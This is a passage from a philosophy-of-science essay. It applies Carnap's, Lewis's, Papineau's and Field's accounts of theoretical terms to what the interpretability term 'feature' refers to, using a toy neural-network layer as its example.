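Carnap was replying to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had thought that nobody could separate a theory's factual content from the meaning it gives its terms. Carnap separated them for the theory as a whole, though not for single axioms. Hempel and Quine admired the construction but, according to Psillos, still saw no point in the distinction, because scientists can revise either part when the evidence goes against the theory. Psillos replies that Carnap never intended statements that are true by meaning to be unrevisable.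 When a theory changes radically, one draws the distinction again within the new theory.

Both the object vectors and the property vectors would satisfy the Carnap sentence, so it doesn't require the features to be any particular set. This suited Carnap, but it doesn't fit the usual way of assigning truth values, in which every word has an extension before we evaluate any sentence. If "feature" already applied to (1, 0) and nothing else, the Ramsey sentence would be true and *Sums* would be false, so the Carnap sentence would be false. The Carnap sentence can be true by meaning only if the axioms help determine what "feature" applies to.

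### Admissible readings

Carnap had described such a role in 1939. A word's interpretation is *direct* if someone states in a metalanguage what the word stands for, and *indirect* if sentences containing the word restrict what it can stand for. Ordinary definitions and sets of axioms both give indirect interpretations. Unlike a definition, a set of axioms may leave several possible extensions for the new word once the old words have theirs, and it can add predictions.

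In the 1959 lecture, Carnap illustrated this with temperature. A rule for using an ordinary thermometer connects the word "temperature" with things people can see, but only over a limited range, because very hot and very cold things require other methods. Each rule interprets the word for some cases, and the laws of physics connect these cases with one another. Carnap thought the rules and laws together still left the interpretation incomplete.

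Andreas turned this idea into an exact definition. A reading is admissible if it meets two conditions: it leaves the base vocabulary as it was, and it makes every axiom true. In symbols, the set of admissible readings is

*S* = MOD(*T*) ∩ EXT(*A*)

where MOD(*T*) contains every structure that satisfies the axioms and EXT(*A*) contains every structure that keeps the given interpretation *A* of the base vocabulary and adds extensions for the theoretical terms. In the example, EXT(*A*) has 256 members and *S* has two.

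Both conditions are necessary. If "activation" applied to (1, 1) alone, the axioms would be true with (1, 1) as the only feature. But this structure changes the meaning of a base word, so it isn't in EXT(*A*). Without the condition that base words keep their meanings, one could make almost any theory true by reinterpreting the evidence.

The Polish logician Marian Przełęcki had given a similar account in 1969. Andreas (2026), in *Notes to Theoretical Terms in Science*, points out two differences. Przełęcki required the sentences that interpret a theoretical term to be true by meaning alone, which conflicts with Carnap's view that single axioms don't divide into definitions and descriptions. But Przełęcki's account is more general because it doesn't assume that the base vocabulary is completely interpreted.

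When theoretical terms have several admissible readings, we need a rule for deciding which sentences are true. Andreas uses supervaluation, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen developed in the 1960s and others have applied to vague words. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. The rule gives these results for the layer.

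| Sentence | Object reading | Property reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are four features. | true | true | true |
| (1, 0) is a feature. | false | true | indeterminate |
| (1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature. | true | true | true |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both features. | false | false | false |
| (1, 0) is a feature or it isn't. | true | true | true |

"(1, 0) is a feature" is indeterminate and not merely unknown, because no further fact about the layer would settle it under these axioms.

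### When the axioms are true

Andreas connects the admissible readings to Ramsey's proposal by proving that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if all the theory's axioms are determinately true.

Suppose first that the Ramsey sentence is true. Then at least one reading keeps the meanings of the base vocabulary and satisfies all the axioms. Such readings are by definition the admissible ones, so every axiom is true on all of them.

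For the other direction, Andreas counts every reading in EXT(*A*) as admissible when no reading satisfies all the axioms, because the axioms have then failed to restrict anything. Suppose that every axiom is determinately true but the Ramsey sentence is false. Then no reading satisfies all the axioms, so every reading in EXT(*A*) is admissible. But since every axiom is determinately true, each of these readings satisfies all the axioms. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true, which contradicts the assumption.

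For the layer, the theorem means that *Sums* and *Economy* are determinately true even though no vector is determinately a feature. A researcher can be entirely right that activations are sums of features even if the claim is not about one particular set of features. Evidence for the axioms of an interpretability theory is therefore not by itself evidence that "feature" has a single extension.

When no reading fits, the rule Andreas prefers keeps "(1, 0) is a feature or it isn't" true and makes most of what people might say about features indeterminate. He acknowledges that this choice is open to debate. One could instead count all sentences with theoretical terms as false. But then "(1, 0) is a feature" and "(1, 0) is not a feature" would both be false, and so would the claim that one or the other holds, so logic would have to change whenever a theory failed.

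He also proves that the valid arguments are the same as in classical logic. If a conclusion follows classically from some premises, it is true on every reading on which they are all true. So if the premises are true on every admissible reading, the conclusion is too. If the conclusion doesn't follow classically, some structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, and one can describe a theory for which that structure is admissible. Researchers can therefore keep using classical logic to reason about features.

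### Adding axioms

Carnap regarded the incompleteness of theoretical terms as an advantage because it left physicists free to add postulates later. Psillos traces this idea to Ramsey, who objected to explicit definitions because adding to a theory would require changing the definitions and hence the meaning of the whole. Partial interpretation allows a term to become more specific as the theory grows.

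In this layer, we can say that a picture *uses* the smallest group of features that sum to its activation. A red cube uses one feature on the object reading, (1, 1), and two on the property reading, (1, 0) and (0, 1). We could then add either of these axioms.

- *One each.* Every picture uses exactly one feature.
- *Reuse.* Every feature serves exactly two kinds of picture.

*One each* rules out the property reading, because on that reading every picture uses two features. Only the object reading is left. *Reuse* rules out the object reading, because each object vector is used for just one kind of picture. It is true on the property reading, where (1, 0) is used for red cubes and red eggs, (0, 1) is used for red cubes and blue cubes, and so on.

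Both simplify things that interpretability researchers already want. *One each* is an extreme form of sparsity, and *Reuse* resembles the idea that a concept is a reusable unit of information. The training objective of a standard sparse autoencoder favors the object reading. If the autoencoder's directions all have length 1, the object reading rebuilds the red cube's activation with one latent of value √2 (about 1.41), while the property reading needs two latents of value 1 each. Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is larger for the property reading. This preference comes from the training objective, so it isn't evidence that the network itself works with objects.

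A new axiom can make an indeterminate sentence true or false. As long as at least one reading remains, it can't make a true sentence false or a false one true, because whatever held on all the earlier readings still holds on those that remain. "There are four features" stays true whether we add *One each* or *Reuse*. But "(1, 0) is a feature" becomes false with *One each* and true with *Reuse*, even though neither axiom mentions (1, 0). Philosophers call this kind of dependence on the whole theory *holism*, and Andreas (2010) formalizes it in *Semantic Holism in Scientific Language*.

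No reading satisfies both new axioms. *One each* requires all four object vectors to be features, and then each of them serves only one kind of picture, which violates *Reuse*. If a single theory contains both axioms, its Ramsey sentence is false and "feature" has no interpretation.

When two theories fit the evidence but contradict each other, Andreas would rather keep them apart and give each its own notion of truth. "(1, 0) is a feature" can then be false in the theory with *One each* and true in the theory with *Reuse* without conflict. He admits that readers may object to how liberal this is. This approach seems right if the two groups of researchers have simply chosen different uses for a word, but wrong if both mean the units that the rest of the network works with. In that case, a later neuron that responds to red things of either shape would be evidence for one side, and relativising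 truth to each theory would hide a real disagreement.

### Truths without a true part

The most familiar objection to supervaluation is that it makes sentences like "(1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature" true even though neither half is true. People normally assume that if "the keys are in the kitchen or the hall" is true, they would find the keys in one of those rooms.

"There is" behaves in the same way. It is true that there are four features in the layer, because there are four on both readings. But the two readings don't overlap, so each of the eight candidates is a feature on one reading and not on the other. It is therefore not true of any particular vector that it is a feature.

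Andreas accepts both results, which he agrees depart from common sense, because he thinks the nature of theoretical terms requires them. If axioms leave several extensions open, a sentence that is true for different reasons on different readings has no single part that makes it true. The layer partly supports him. "(1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature" follows from *Sums*, because the activation of a red cube requires one or the other. Anyone who refused to call it true would have to give up *Sums* or ordinary logic.

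The results are still awkward in practice, because people use such sentences to guide a search. A researcher who learns that one of two directions is a feature will run experiments to find out which, and under indeterminacy no experiment on the layer's activations could succeed. Researchers who hope to list every feature in a model would also need to restate their goal, because any single list of the layer's features is neither true nor false. It is true that the features are either the four object vectors or the four property vectors, so researchers could establish a set of candidate lists but not which one is correct.

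A more technical objection concerns the word "determinately". On the supervaluation rule, "(1, 0) is determinately a feature" follows from "(1, 0) is a feature", because whenever the premise is true on every admissible reading, so is the conclusion. Classical logic would then let us infer the conditional "If (1, 0) is a feature, it is determinately a feature". But this conditional isn't true in the example. On the property reading, its first part is true, but its second part is false because the object reading is also admissible. So one of the ordinary rules for reasoning from a supposition fails.

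The proof that ordinary reasoning survives still holds, because it covers only sentences without words like "determinately". Researchers can avoid the difficulty by using "determinately" to comment on a theory but not in arguments within the theory. This is a restriction, and anyone who wants to reason about indeterminacy and features in the same language has to watch for the difficulty.

### Vagueness about which readings are admissible

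The example so far has a sharp boundary between its two admissible readings and the 254 inadmissible ones only because its axioms are exact. Interpretability researchers rely on axioms that contain words like "few", and people may disagree about where such words stop applying.

Suppose the theory of the layer included the axiom that each picture uses only a few features. If two counts as few, both readings remain admissible and "(1, 0) is a feature" is indeterminate. If it doesn't, only the object reading remains and the sentence is false. Since nothing settles which standard is right, it seems indeterminate whether the sentence is indeterminate.

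Applying supervaluation a second time, so that a sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible reading under every reasonable standard, doesn't remove the vagueness, because "reasonable" is vague too. A third application would have the same problem. Przełęcki's more general account helps with a related case, in which the base vocabulary is vague. For example, "activation" might cover only the activations on pictures from the training set, or those on any picture that someone could feed to the network. The account allows several interpretations of the base words as well as of the theoretical ones. This accommodates more vagueness but doesn't provide a point at which the vagueness ends.

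Small changes to exact axioms have similar effects. If we replace *Economy* with the requirement that no feature is redundant, meaning that removing any feature would make *Sums* false, ten readings qualify, although the new requirement sounds much like the old one. They are the original two and eight mixtures with five features each, such as the one that treats red pictures by property and blue pictures by object. "There are four features" was true under *Economy* but is now indeterminate. Nothing researchers ordinarily say about simplicity would settle which version to use.

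The sentence "(1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature" is much more robust. It is true on the two readings that satisfy the original theory, the ten that satisfy the weaker one, and all 47 that satisfy *Sums* alone. So even if there is no sharp set of admissible readings, we can compare sentences by how much of the theory they depend on. A claim that holds under every plausible version of the axioms is safer than one that needs an exact definition of economy, even if the supervaluation rule counts both as true.

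### Carnap's epsilon operator

At the end of the 1959 lecture, Carnap proposed to define theoretical terms explicitly in the observation language, using a device from the mathematician David Hilbert instead of supervaluation. He had long assumed that such definitions were impossible, and had found this solution only a few weeks earlier.

Hilbert's *epsilon operator* forms a name for some member of a class without specifying which. If *P* is a property, ε*x* *P*(*x*) stands for something that has *P*, provided anything does. Its single axiom is

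*P*(*x*) → *P*(ε*x* *P*(*x*))

Carnap gave the example of a number *a*, defined as the epsilon-representative of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. It follows that *a* is one of these three and is not 7. But no calculation or observation could establish whether *a* is 1, because the definition does not specify which of the three it is.

For the layer, Carnap's definition would be

*F* = ε*X* *T*(*X*)

so that the features are some set that satisfies the axioms. If there is such a set, Hilbert's axiom guarantees that *F* satisfies them too, which is exactly the Carnap sentence. The definition therefore does the work of the earlier meaning postulate, and Psillos shows that one can go on to define each theoretical term separately when a theory has several. Lewis, by contrast, demanded that exactly one set satisfy the axioms, and Carnap deliberately avoided this demand.

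Logicians usually interpret the operator by supposing that it picks one member from each class that has any. On this interpretation, the features are either the object vectors or the property vectors, and every sentence about them is true or false. One half of "(1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature" is then true, and "There are four features" is true because of four particular vectors. The rule for reasoning from a supposition also holds without exception. This interpretation should appeal to anyone who objects to supervaluation for its odd logic.

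The drawback is that the operator's choice can make a sentence true when nothing else does. If the operator happens to pick the property vectors, "(1, 0) is a feature" is true, even though the network, the axioms and the way researchers use the word all fit the object vectors equally well. A defender could reply that the choice is only a convenience, and that nobody should assert a sentence whose truth depends on it. Researchers could then assert only the sentences that are true whichever admissible set the operator picks, which are the same sentences that supervaluation counts as true.

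The two approaches differ more when a theory grows. Suppose the operator picks the object vectors for the original theory, and researchers then add *Reuse*. This leaves only the property reading, so the operator must pick the property vectors, and "(1, 0) is a feature" changes from false to true. On the supervaluation account, the same sentence changes from indeterminate to true. Carnap wanted physicists to be able to make a term more specific without taking back what they had said, so supervaluation seems to serve his purpose better than his own operator does, at least as the operator is usually interpreted.

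### Axioms with exceptions

All the accounts so far need at least one reading on which every axiom is true, and a single exception, like the circle of weekdays, can leave none. Suppose a blurred picture of a red cube gives the activation (0.5, 0.5). No set of candidates sums to this, so *Sums* is false on all 256 readings. The rule for failed theories then makes all 256 admissible, including the one on which nothing is a feature. Even "(1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature" becomes indeterminate. It seems absurd that one blurred picture should remove so much of the meaning of "feature" when the other pictures give the same activations as before.

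Physics has the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have some understanding of the terms of classical mechanics although the theory doesn't apply everywhere, and that classical electrodynamics appears to be inconsistent yet meaningful. Andreas proposed a remedy in *Modular semantics for theories* (2018), whose abstract on PhilArchive describes a method that accepts the instances of universal axioms selectively. The method ranks readings by how well they satisfy the theory, rather than requiring a reading to satisfy it completely. Theoretical terms have the extensions they receive on the best readings.

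An *instance* of *Sums* is the claim that one particular activation is a sum of distinct features. Including the one for the blurred picture, there are five instances. The simplest way to rank readings is to put one above another if it satisfies every instance that the other satisfies and at least one more. No reading satisfies the instance for the blurred picture, but the 47 that satisfied *Sums* before still satisfy the other four, and all other readings satisfy fewer. The 47 therefore rank highest. If *Economy* now means that no smaller set does as well, it again selects the object reading and the property reading, and the sentences in the table above regain their earlier values.

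Ranking readings is better than weakening the axiom to allow for exceptions. Suppose researchers replaced *Sums* with the claim that most activations are sums of distinct features. Three of the five activations would be a majority, and the smallest sets that account for three activations consist of three object vectors. There are four such sets, each leaving out one kind of object. The theory would then imply that the layer has only three features, and the property reading would no longer be admissible. Ranking lets researchers keep the strict axiom and apply it wherever it can hold, which is closer to what they do when they treat the circle as an exception and keep looking for directions elsewhere.

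Ranking doesn't always reduce the number of readings. With the four clear pictures, for example, it doesn't if *Sums* and *Economy* are strict while *One each* and *Reuse* may have exceptions. The object reading then satisfies *One each* for all four kinds of picture but violates *Reuse* for all four of its features, and the property reading does the reverse. Neither satisfies everything that the other does, so neither ranks above the other, and "(1, 0) is a feature" is indeterminate again. This is still better than having no admissible reading, because "There are four features" remains true.

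Counting violations doesn't give researchers a good reason to prefer either reading. Each reading has four violations if they are counted by kind of picture. But if the researchers had a thousand pictures and counted each one separately, the property reading would violate *One each* a thousand times, while the object reading would still violate *Reuse* only four times. That difference depends on the size of the collection, which has nothing to do with how the network works. To prefer one reading, researchers would need a reason to think that violating one axiom matters more than violating the other, and neither the axioms nor the activations give one.

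## One referent or none, and what happens when the theory changes

Carnap allowed a theory to leave its terms with several acceptable extensions, but David Lewis did not. Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) treats a theory as a description and its new terms as names for whatever fits that description. Suppose a plumber hears dripping behind a wall and says, "There's a joint in there that leaks when the hot tap runs. Call it J." If exactly one joint leaks, "J" names it. If the pipes are dry and the noise comes from the roof, "J" names nothing. If two joints leak, Carnap would say that J is one of them and nothing settles which, while Lewis would say that "J" also names nothing in this case.

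### Three postulates

Lewis called anything that satisfies a theory's axioms, with the old words keeping their meanings, a *realization* of the theory. He replaced the Carnap sentence with three postulates, which cover theories with one realization, none, and more than one. For a theory *T* whose only theoretical term is *F*, the set of features, they are:

- If exactly one set satisfies the axioms, the features satisfy them: ∃*Y* ∀*X* (*T*(*X*) ↔ *X* = *Y*) → *T*(*F*)
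- If no set satisfies the axioms, *F* names nothing: ¬∃*X* *T*(*X*) → ¬∃*X* (*X* = *F*)
- If more than one set satisfies the axioms, *F* names nothing: (∃*X* *T*(*X*) ∧ ¬∃*Y* ∀*X* (*T*(*X*) ↔ *X* = *Y*)) → ¬∃*X* (*X* = *F*)

The expression ∃*Y* ∀*X* (*T*(*X*) ↔ *X* = *Y*) means that there is a set *Y* that satisfies the axioms and no other set does. Together the postulates amount to a definition, in which ι is read as "the":

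*F* = ι*Y* ∀*X* (*T*(*X*) ↔ *X* = *Y*)

The features are the one set that satisfies the axioms. If a theory has several new terms, we look for a list of things that together satisfy the axioms, and each term names its own item on the list.

The postulate for one realization follows from the Carnap sentence. The postulate for no realization goes further, because the Carnap sentence puts no condition on *F* when the theory fails. Lewis thought the Carnap sentence was too modest here. We say there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought was released in burning, and nobody supposes that the word stands for something we can't hope to identify.

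Lewis's postulate for theories with several realizations conflicts with the Carnap sentence. If a theory has two realizations, the Carnap sentence implies that *F* satisfies the axioms and so names something, while Lewis's postulate implies that it names nothing. Anyone who took both to be true by meaning alone could deduce, without examining any network, that no theory has two realizations.

One has to choose in the case of the layer that sorts red and blue cubes and eggs, because both the object vectors and the property vectors satisfy *Sums* and *Economy*. The table compares the supervaluation version of Carnap's view with Lewis's view. It follows Lewis in counting as false any sentence that places something in a set that doesn't exist.

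| Sentence | On Carnap's view | On Lewis's view |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of candidates satisfies the axioms. | true | true |
| Every activation is a sum of distinct features. | true | false |
| There are four features. | true | false |
| (1, 0) is a feature. | indeterminate | false |
| (1, 0) is not a feature. | indeterminate | true |
| (1, 0) or (1, 1) is a feature. | true | false |
| (1, 0) is a feature or it isn't. | true | true |
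| There are no features. | false | true |

Lewis's view avoids indeterminacy, and every sentence in the table behaves as expected in classical logic. But it makes the theory false for a layer whose activations can be rebuilt exactly from four vectors. It also makes some true sentences misleading. A researcher who learned that (1, 0) isn't a feature might take this as support for the object vectors, even though (1, 1) isn't a feature either.

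On this view, "feature" would still have a meaning even if it named nothing. Lewis identified a term's sense with a rule that specifies what, if anything, the term refers to in each possible situation, so a term like "Santa Claus" can have a sense without a referent. The same rule could give "feature" a referent in one layer and none in the next.

### Why insist on a single referent?

Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope that a theory has a single realization, though he did not think logic guarantees one. He knew of nothing in the way they propose theories to suggest that they hope for less. If they can usually avoid multiple realizations, it does little harm to count a theory that has them as a failure. He also thought that the alternative, letting terms name an arbitrarily chosen realization, conflicts with our ordinary impression that we understand the terms of a true theory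 without making any such choice.

One of Lewis's examples comes close to the situation in interpretability. A theory describes a machine by its internal states without specifying their physical nature. When the machine is in one state, a certain input causes it to enter another and produce a certain output. Later, someone works out the whole mechanism. Lewis expected that only one set of physical states in it would obey the theory's laws.

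The cube layer doesn't seem to meet this expectation, since everything about its activations is known and two sets of vectors still qualify. But the laws of Lewis's machine contain the word "causes", and neither *Sums* nor *Economy* does. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that the old vocabulary must include words for physical links such as causation, because a definition without them will inevitably allow unintended interpretations. Adding an axiom about the rest of the network shows the effect of including them.

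- *Readout.* For each feature, there is a later neuron that this feature causes to fire and that no other feature causes to fire.

If the later neurons respond to red things, blue things, cubes and eggs, only the property reading satisfies *Readout*, so "feature" names the property vectors. The object reading fails because it counts (1, 1) and (1, −1) as different features, and both cause the neuron for red things to fire. If there is instead one later neuron for each of the four kinds of picture, "feature" names the object vectors. But if the network contains all eight neurons, both readings qualify, and by Lewis's rule "feature" again names nothing. The rule then implies that the layer has no features, which is hard to accept because later neurons use both sets of vectors.

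Lewis regarded his disagreement with Carnap as partly an empirical question about language. If people call a theory false when they come to think it has several realizations, Lewis is right about what its terms mean, and if they call it true, Carnap is. Interpretability offers a little evidence, and it is mixed. *PhysSAE* accepted differing dictionaries as equally valid without concluding that anything was wrong with the theory, which fits Carnap. Paulo and Belrose thought it more likely that their dictionaries were incomplete, which leaves room for a single full list and fits Lewis's hope. Lewis wrote that if people can't decide what to say, the two accounts are rival proposals for making the language more exact, and existing usage doesn't favour either.

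### Theories that are only nearly true

A theory with one small error has no realization, so strictly its terms name nothing. Lewis suggested that the terms might still name whatever comes nearest to satisfying the theory, if it comes near enough. One could then treat a slightly weaker theory as the one that introduced the terms. In the cube layer, for example, the weaker theory might require only that the activations of clear pictures be sums of features. If the activations of a blurred picture were not such a sum, that would refute a further hypothesis about features, but the word "feature" would still have a referent.

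Lewis also pointed out that weakening a theory makes it more likely to have at least one realization, but more likely to have several. If a researcher relaxes the axioms for "feature" to make sure that something satisfies them, a second candidate may satisfy them too. On Lewis's account, the word would then still name nothing, because more than one candidate fits.

Two years later, Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, proposed a more general version. As Papineau reports it, a term refers to the one thing, if any, that satisfies most of the assumptions people make with the term. If there are three assumptions, that thing must satisfy at least two. In the cube layer, "feature" still names nothing under this version, because two readings each satisfy three of the four axioms *Sums*, *Economy*, *One each* and *Reuse*. The object reading violates only *Reuse*, and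 the property reading violates only *One each*.

So Lewis relaxed the demand that the whole theory be true, but in 1972 he still required a single referent. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* finds something like the unique-realization account in his papers from 1966 to about 2001. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls a later form of Lewis's view "global descriptivism". On this view, the correct interpretation of everything a person believes is roughly the permitted one that comes closest to making it all true. Choosing the closest interpretation removes the need to decide how much has to be true, but it doesn't by itself break a tie, and the two readings of the cube layer are tied.

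### Are these really definitions?

Unlike an ordinary definition, Lewis's definition of *F* adds a claim about the cube layer. The axioms for the layer imply, in the base vocabulary, only that at least one set satisfies them. With the definition added, they imply that exactly one set does, which is false. Lewis accepted that his definitions add claims to a theory. He held that a scientist who presents a theory as introducing new terms also implicitly asserts their definitions, and that the audience understands this.

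Some philosophers doubt that the formula is a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bealer (1978) argued that Lewis's formulas are neither proper explicit definitions nor functional ones. He was writing about functionalism, the view that mental states can be defined by how they work together as causes and effects, even though they can't be given an ordinary definition in physiological terms. If he is right, Lewis has not shown how to do without theoretical terms. But someone who wanted only a rule for what "feature" refers to could still adopt the three postulates.

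Lewis's logic raises a separate difficulty. He needed one that allows names without referents, and he borrowed a system from the logician Dana Scott in which an identity between two empty names is always true. This rule keeps the definition of *F* true when *F* names nothing, because the description that defines it then names nothing either. But the rule also makes "phlogiston is caloric" true, because neither phlogiston nor caloric (the fluid that people once thought heat consisted of) exists. Likewise, if neither "the features" nor "the circuits" named anything in some network, "the features are the circuits" would be true of that network.

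David Balcarras takes up this problem in *Defining theoretical terms* (2026). In the abstract, on his PhilPeople page, he calls the rule implausible and recommends a weaker logic for empty names, with classical second-order logic as an alternative. He also defends the account's controversial claim that a true theory that introduces new terms has exactly one realization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees with Bealer's criticism but defends Lewis's general approach with qualifications.

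### Imprecise definitions with a definite referent

Lewis assumed that we can tell which claims belong to the theory that defines a term. Scientists rarely say which of their claims are definitions, and there may be no fact about which ones are. Papineau accepts this but argues that it usually does no harm.

He divides the accepted assumptions about a term into those that definitely help define it, those that perhaps do and those that definitely don't. Suppose that three assumptions definitely define "atom": atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate, each element has its own kind, and the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. Having a nucleus may also be part of the definition, or it may only be something physicists found out. Either way, the word refers to the same thing, because only one sort of thing meets the three definite conditions, and it has a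 nucleus.

The reasoning works whenever exactly one thing satisfies the definite assumptions and that thing also satisfies the doubtful ones. The border between the two groups can be vague, as long as the clearly definite assumptions single out the referent. Papineau also considers a version without groups, in which some assumptions count for more than others and the referent is whatever gets a reasonably high score.

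Suppose that, in the cube layer, *Sums*, *Economy* and *Reuse* are definitely part of the definition of "feature", and it is unsettled whether "no feature is itself an activation" is too. Only the property vectors satisfy the three definite axioms, and none of them is an activation, so "feature" names the property vectors whether or not the fourth axiom is included. If the status of *Reuse* is also unsettled, the remaining definite axioms have two realizations, and it is unsettled whether "feature" names the property vectors or nothing.

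Papineau gives real examples of both ways this can go wrong. The definite assumptions about "gene" are too weak to single out one kind of thing, because several kinds of chunks of DNA satisfy them. The assumptions about "straight line" were too strong for anything to satisfy. People took it for granted that the shortest path between two points obeys Euclid's geometry, and physicists then showed that in real space it doesn't. The earlier use of the words didn't settle whether there are no straight lines or there are straight lines that break Euclid's rules.

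The circle of weekdays looks like the case of straight lines, since whether it is a feature depends on whether linearity is part of what "feature" means. Papineau suggests testing such cases by asking the people who use a term what they would conclude if an assumption failed. Bereska and Gavves, who treat linearity as a hypothesis, would presumably say that some features aren't directions. Greenspan and colleagues, who treat it as close to a definition, might not. We would expect this disagreement if linearity is in the doubtful group.

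Papineau recommends tightening a term's definition when its imprecision causes trouble, but he doubts that there is usually a right way to do it. Physicists once thought that caloric and electricity were both fluids that flowed between bodies. They were wrong about both, but we now say that electricity exists and caloric does not. He guesses that the difference comes from how the scientists wanted to present themselves. Those who see their work as continuing a tradition keep its vocabulary, while those who want to break with it say that the old thing never existed. No factual information is lost either way, because people can always describe what exists without the disputed word.

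Papineau's optimism depends on the harmful cases being rare, which he assumes without counting them. That assumption may be reasonable for "atom", because chemists had one kind of thing in mind. It is harder to justify for "feature", because researchers haven't shown that any agreed core of assumptions picks out a single set of things in a real network.

### From neurons to directions to circles

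Researchers kept the word "feature" when they moved from studying neurons to studying directions. Some now look for structures with more than one dimension, because language models have been found to represent the days of the week in a circle. Theories of reference differ on whether such changes correct mistakes about features or apply the word to something else.

On a purely descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits the theory's description, so its referent depends on which theory one uses. Lewis considered two policies for choosing the theory and found both defensible, though each has drawbacks. One is to define a term by the theory that people currently accept. Someone who says that features are directions then doesn't disagree with someone who once said they were neurons, because the word has changed its meaning. But on this policy meanings change continually without anyone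 noticing. Two people who disagreed slightly about how sparse activations are would mean different things by "feature", and someone who hadn't made up their mind would mean nothing in particular.

The other policy is to keep the definition from the theory that introduced the term, and to let the term name whatever comes closest to satisfying it. This makes it possible for later researchers to disagree with earlier ones. It also makes historians the authorities on what terms mean. Lewis said that the historian of physics knows more than the physicist about what "electron" means, even though the physicist is the expert on electrons.

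Under this policy, two candidates for "feature" fit equally well in the layer whose two neurons each mix colour with shape. If the original theory was that a feature is a single neuron that stands for a single concept, the neurons meet only the first condition, and the directions for colour and for shape meet only the second. If being a neuron matters more, the early researchers were talking about neurons, and their successors changed the subject. If standing for one concept matters more, the early researchers had a false belief about features, and their successors corrected it.

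Researchers stopped equating features with neurons because they found that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This suggests that they were correcting a belief about features, not changing what the word meant. The finding counts against neurons being features only if a feature is already expected to stand for one thing. If "feature" had simply meant "neuron", researchers would have concluded that features are messier than they had thought. This is good evidence of what the word meant to the researchers who changed their minds, but weaker evidence of what it meant to those who first used it.

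There is no matching argument for the weekday circle. When Engels and colleagues described it, researchers were using both *linearity* and the requirement that a feature not decompose into simpler parts, and they could give up either one.

None of this implies that a change of belief must change a term's meaning. Many philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s feared that it must, and that scientists with different theories could therefore never really disagree. Papineau points out that a person can use a definition without believing the theory it comes from. For example, chemists who gave up phlogiston needed the old meaning of the word to deny that phlogiston existed.

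### Naming by pointing

Causal theories of reference, which became popular in the 1970s, avoid the problem by making reference independent of description. In Saul Kripke's version, someone names a thing in a kind of baptism, and later speakers inherit the reference from those who taught them the name. "Aristotle" refers to the man who received that name, even if everything we believe about him is false. If "feature" works like this, the word kept the same referent from neurons to circles while beliefs about that referent improved.

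It is hard to say what the first researchers baptised. Suppose one of them pointed to a neuron in an image model that is active on pictures of dogs and said "That's a feature." The gesture equally picks out the neuron, the part of the network's computation that the neuron belongs to, and a direction in activation space, since every neuron lies along one of the axes. In other layers, a direction need not line up with any neuron, so it matters which of these the speaker meant. Specifying that requires a description, which brings back the question the baptism was supposed to avoid.

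Papineau also objects that a causal theory tends to supply a referent for words that have none. On such a theory, "phlogiston" could end up referring to air without oxygen, since that was present when chemists used the word. Likewise, it could hardly turn out that there are no features, because something was active when the first researcher pointed. His other objection is that physicists introduced words like "neutrino" and "quark" before anyone had a sample to point to. The Anthropic researchers' definition of a feature, as whatever a large enough network would give a neuron to, also provides no sample, because that network doesn't exist.

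The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that science students learn from current textbooks and articles, and seldom from the occasion when someone introduced a term. It describes mixtures of causal and descriptive ideas as more promising and cites Psillos's 1999 account as an example. On that account, a term refers to whatever satisfies its *core causal description*, which covers what the thing does to produce the phenomena and leaves out most other beliefs about it. An old and a new term refer to the same thing if their referents play the same causal role and the new core description includes the properties that the old one treated as making the thing the kind it is.

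This account gives the clearest case for a correction. Suppose the core description of a colour feature is "what makes later layers respond to colour". In the layer with mixed neurons, the direction for colour does this, and neither neuron does so alone. Then the early researchers were referring to the direction all along, although they misdescribed it. If later layers use the whole circle to do arithmetic with weekdays, the circle qualifies for the same reason.

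The account works only if certain properties make something a feature, and the Encyclopedia objects that Psillos never explains how to recognise such properties. He infers that they exist from the assumption that nature is divided into kinds. That assumption is plausible for electrons, which are alike everywhere, but interpretability researchers disagree partly about whether features form a kind in this sense. If having one dimension is one of these properties, the circle is not a feature, whatever it does.

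### Partial denotation

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a way to avoid choosing. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), he considered the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which grows with its speed. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. Newton's followers believed that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which at such speeds is true only of relativistic mass.

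Field concluded that no fact settles whether physicists before relativity used "mass" to mean rest mass or relativistic mass. He said the word *partially denoted* both, and he applied the supervaluation rule to sentences containing it. A sentence is true if it is true for both quantities, false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "A body's mass never falls when it speeds up" is true, because rest mass stays the same and relativistic mass rises. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither true nor false, because it holds for relativistic mass but not for rest mass. Under Lewis's strict rule, by contrast, the physicists' word would refer to nothing.

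On Field's approach, "feature" in the early work on image models might partially denote neurons and partially denote directions that stand for one concept. In a layer where each neuron stands for one concept, the two coincide, so early claims about its features are simply true or false. In a layer with mixed neurons, "some features respond to several unrelated things" is indeterminate, because it is true of the neurons and false of the directions. On this reading, when researchers moved to directions, they narrowed the word to one of the two things it had partially denoted, without correcting an error about features or changing the subject.

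This seems more faithful than a forced choice for people who had no reason to distinguish the two. It is less convincing for people who already had a view. If early researchers would have stopped calling a neuron a "feature" as soon as they saw that it was mixed, their usage already favoured directions, and the change is better described as a correction.

Partial denotation also needs a list of candidate referents, which the account doesn't supply. Field could name two quantities because relativity had already separated them, but interpretability has no comparable successor theory. For the weekday circle, one can list the two directions that span it and the circle as a whole, and say that "feature" now partially denotes both, but later researchers may settle on a candidate that isn't on the list.

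## Whether almost any reading can be made to fit

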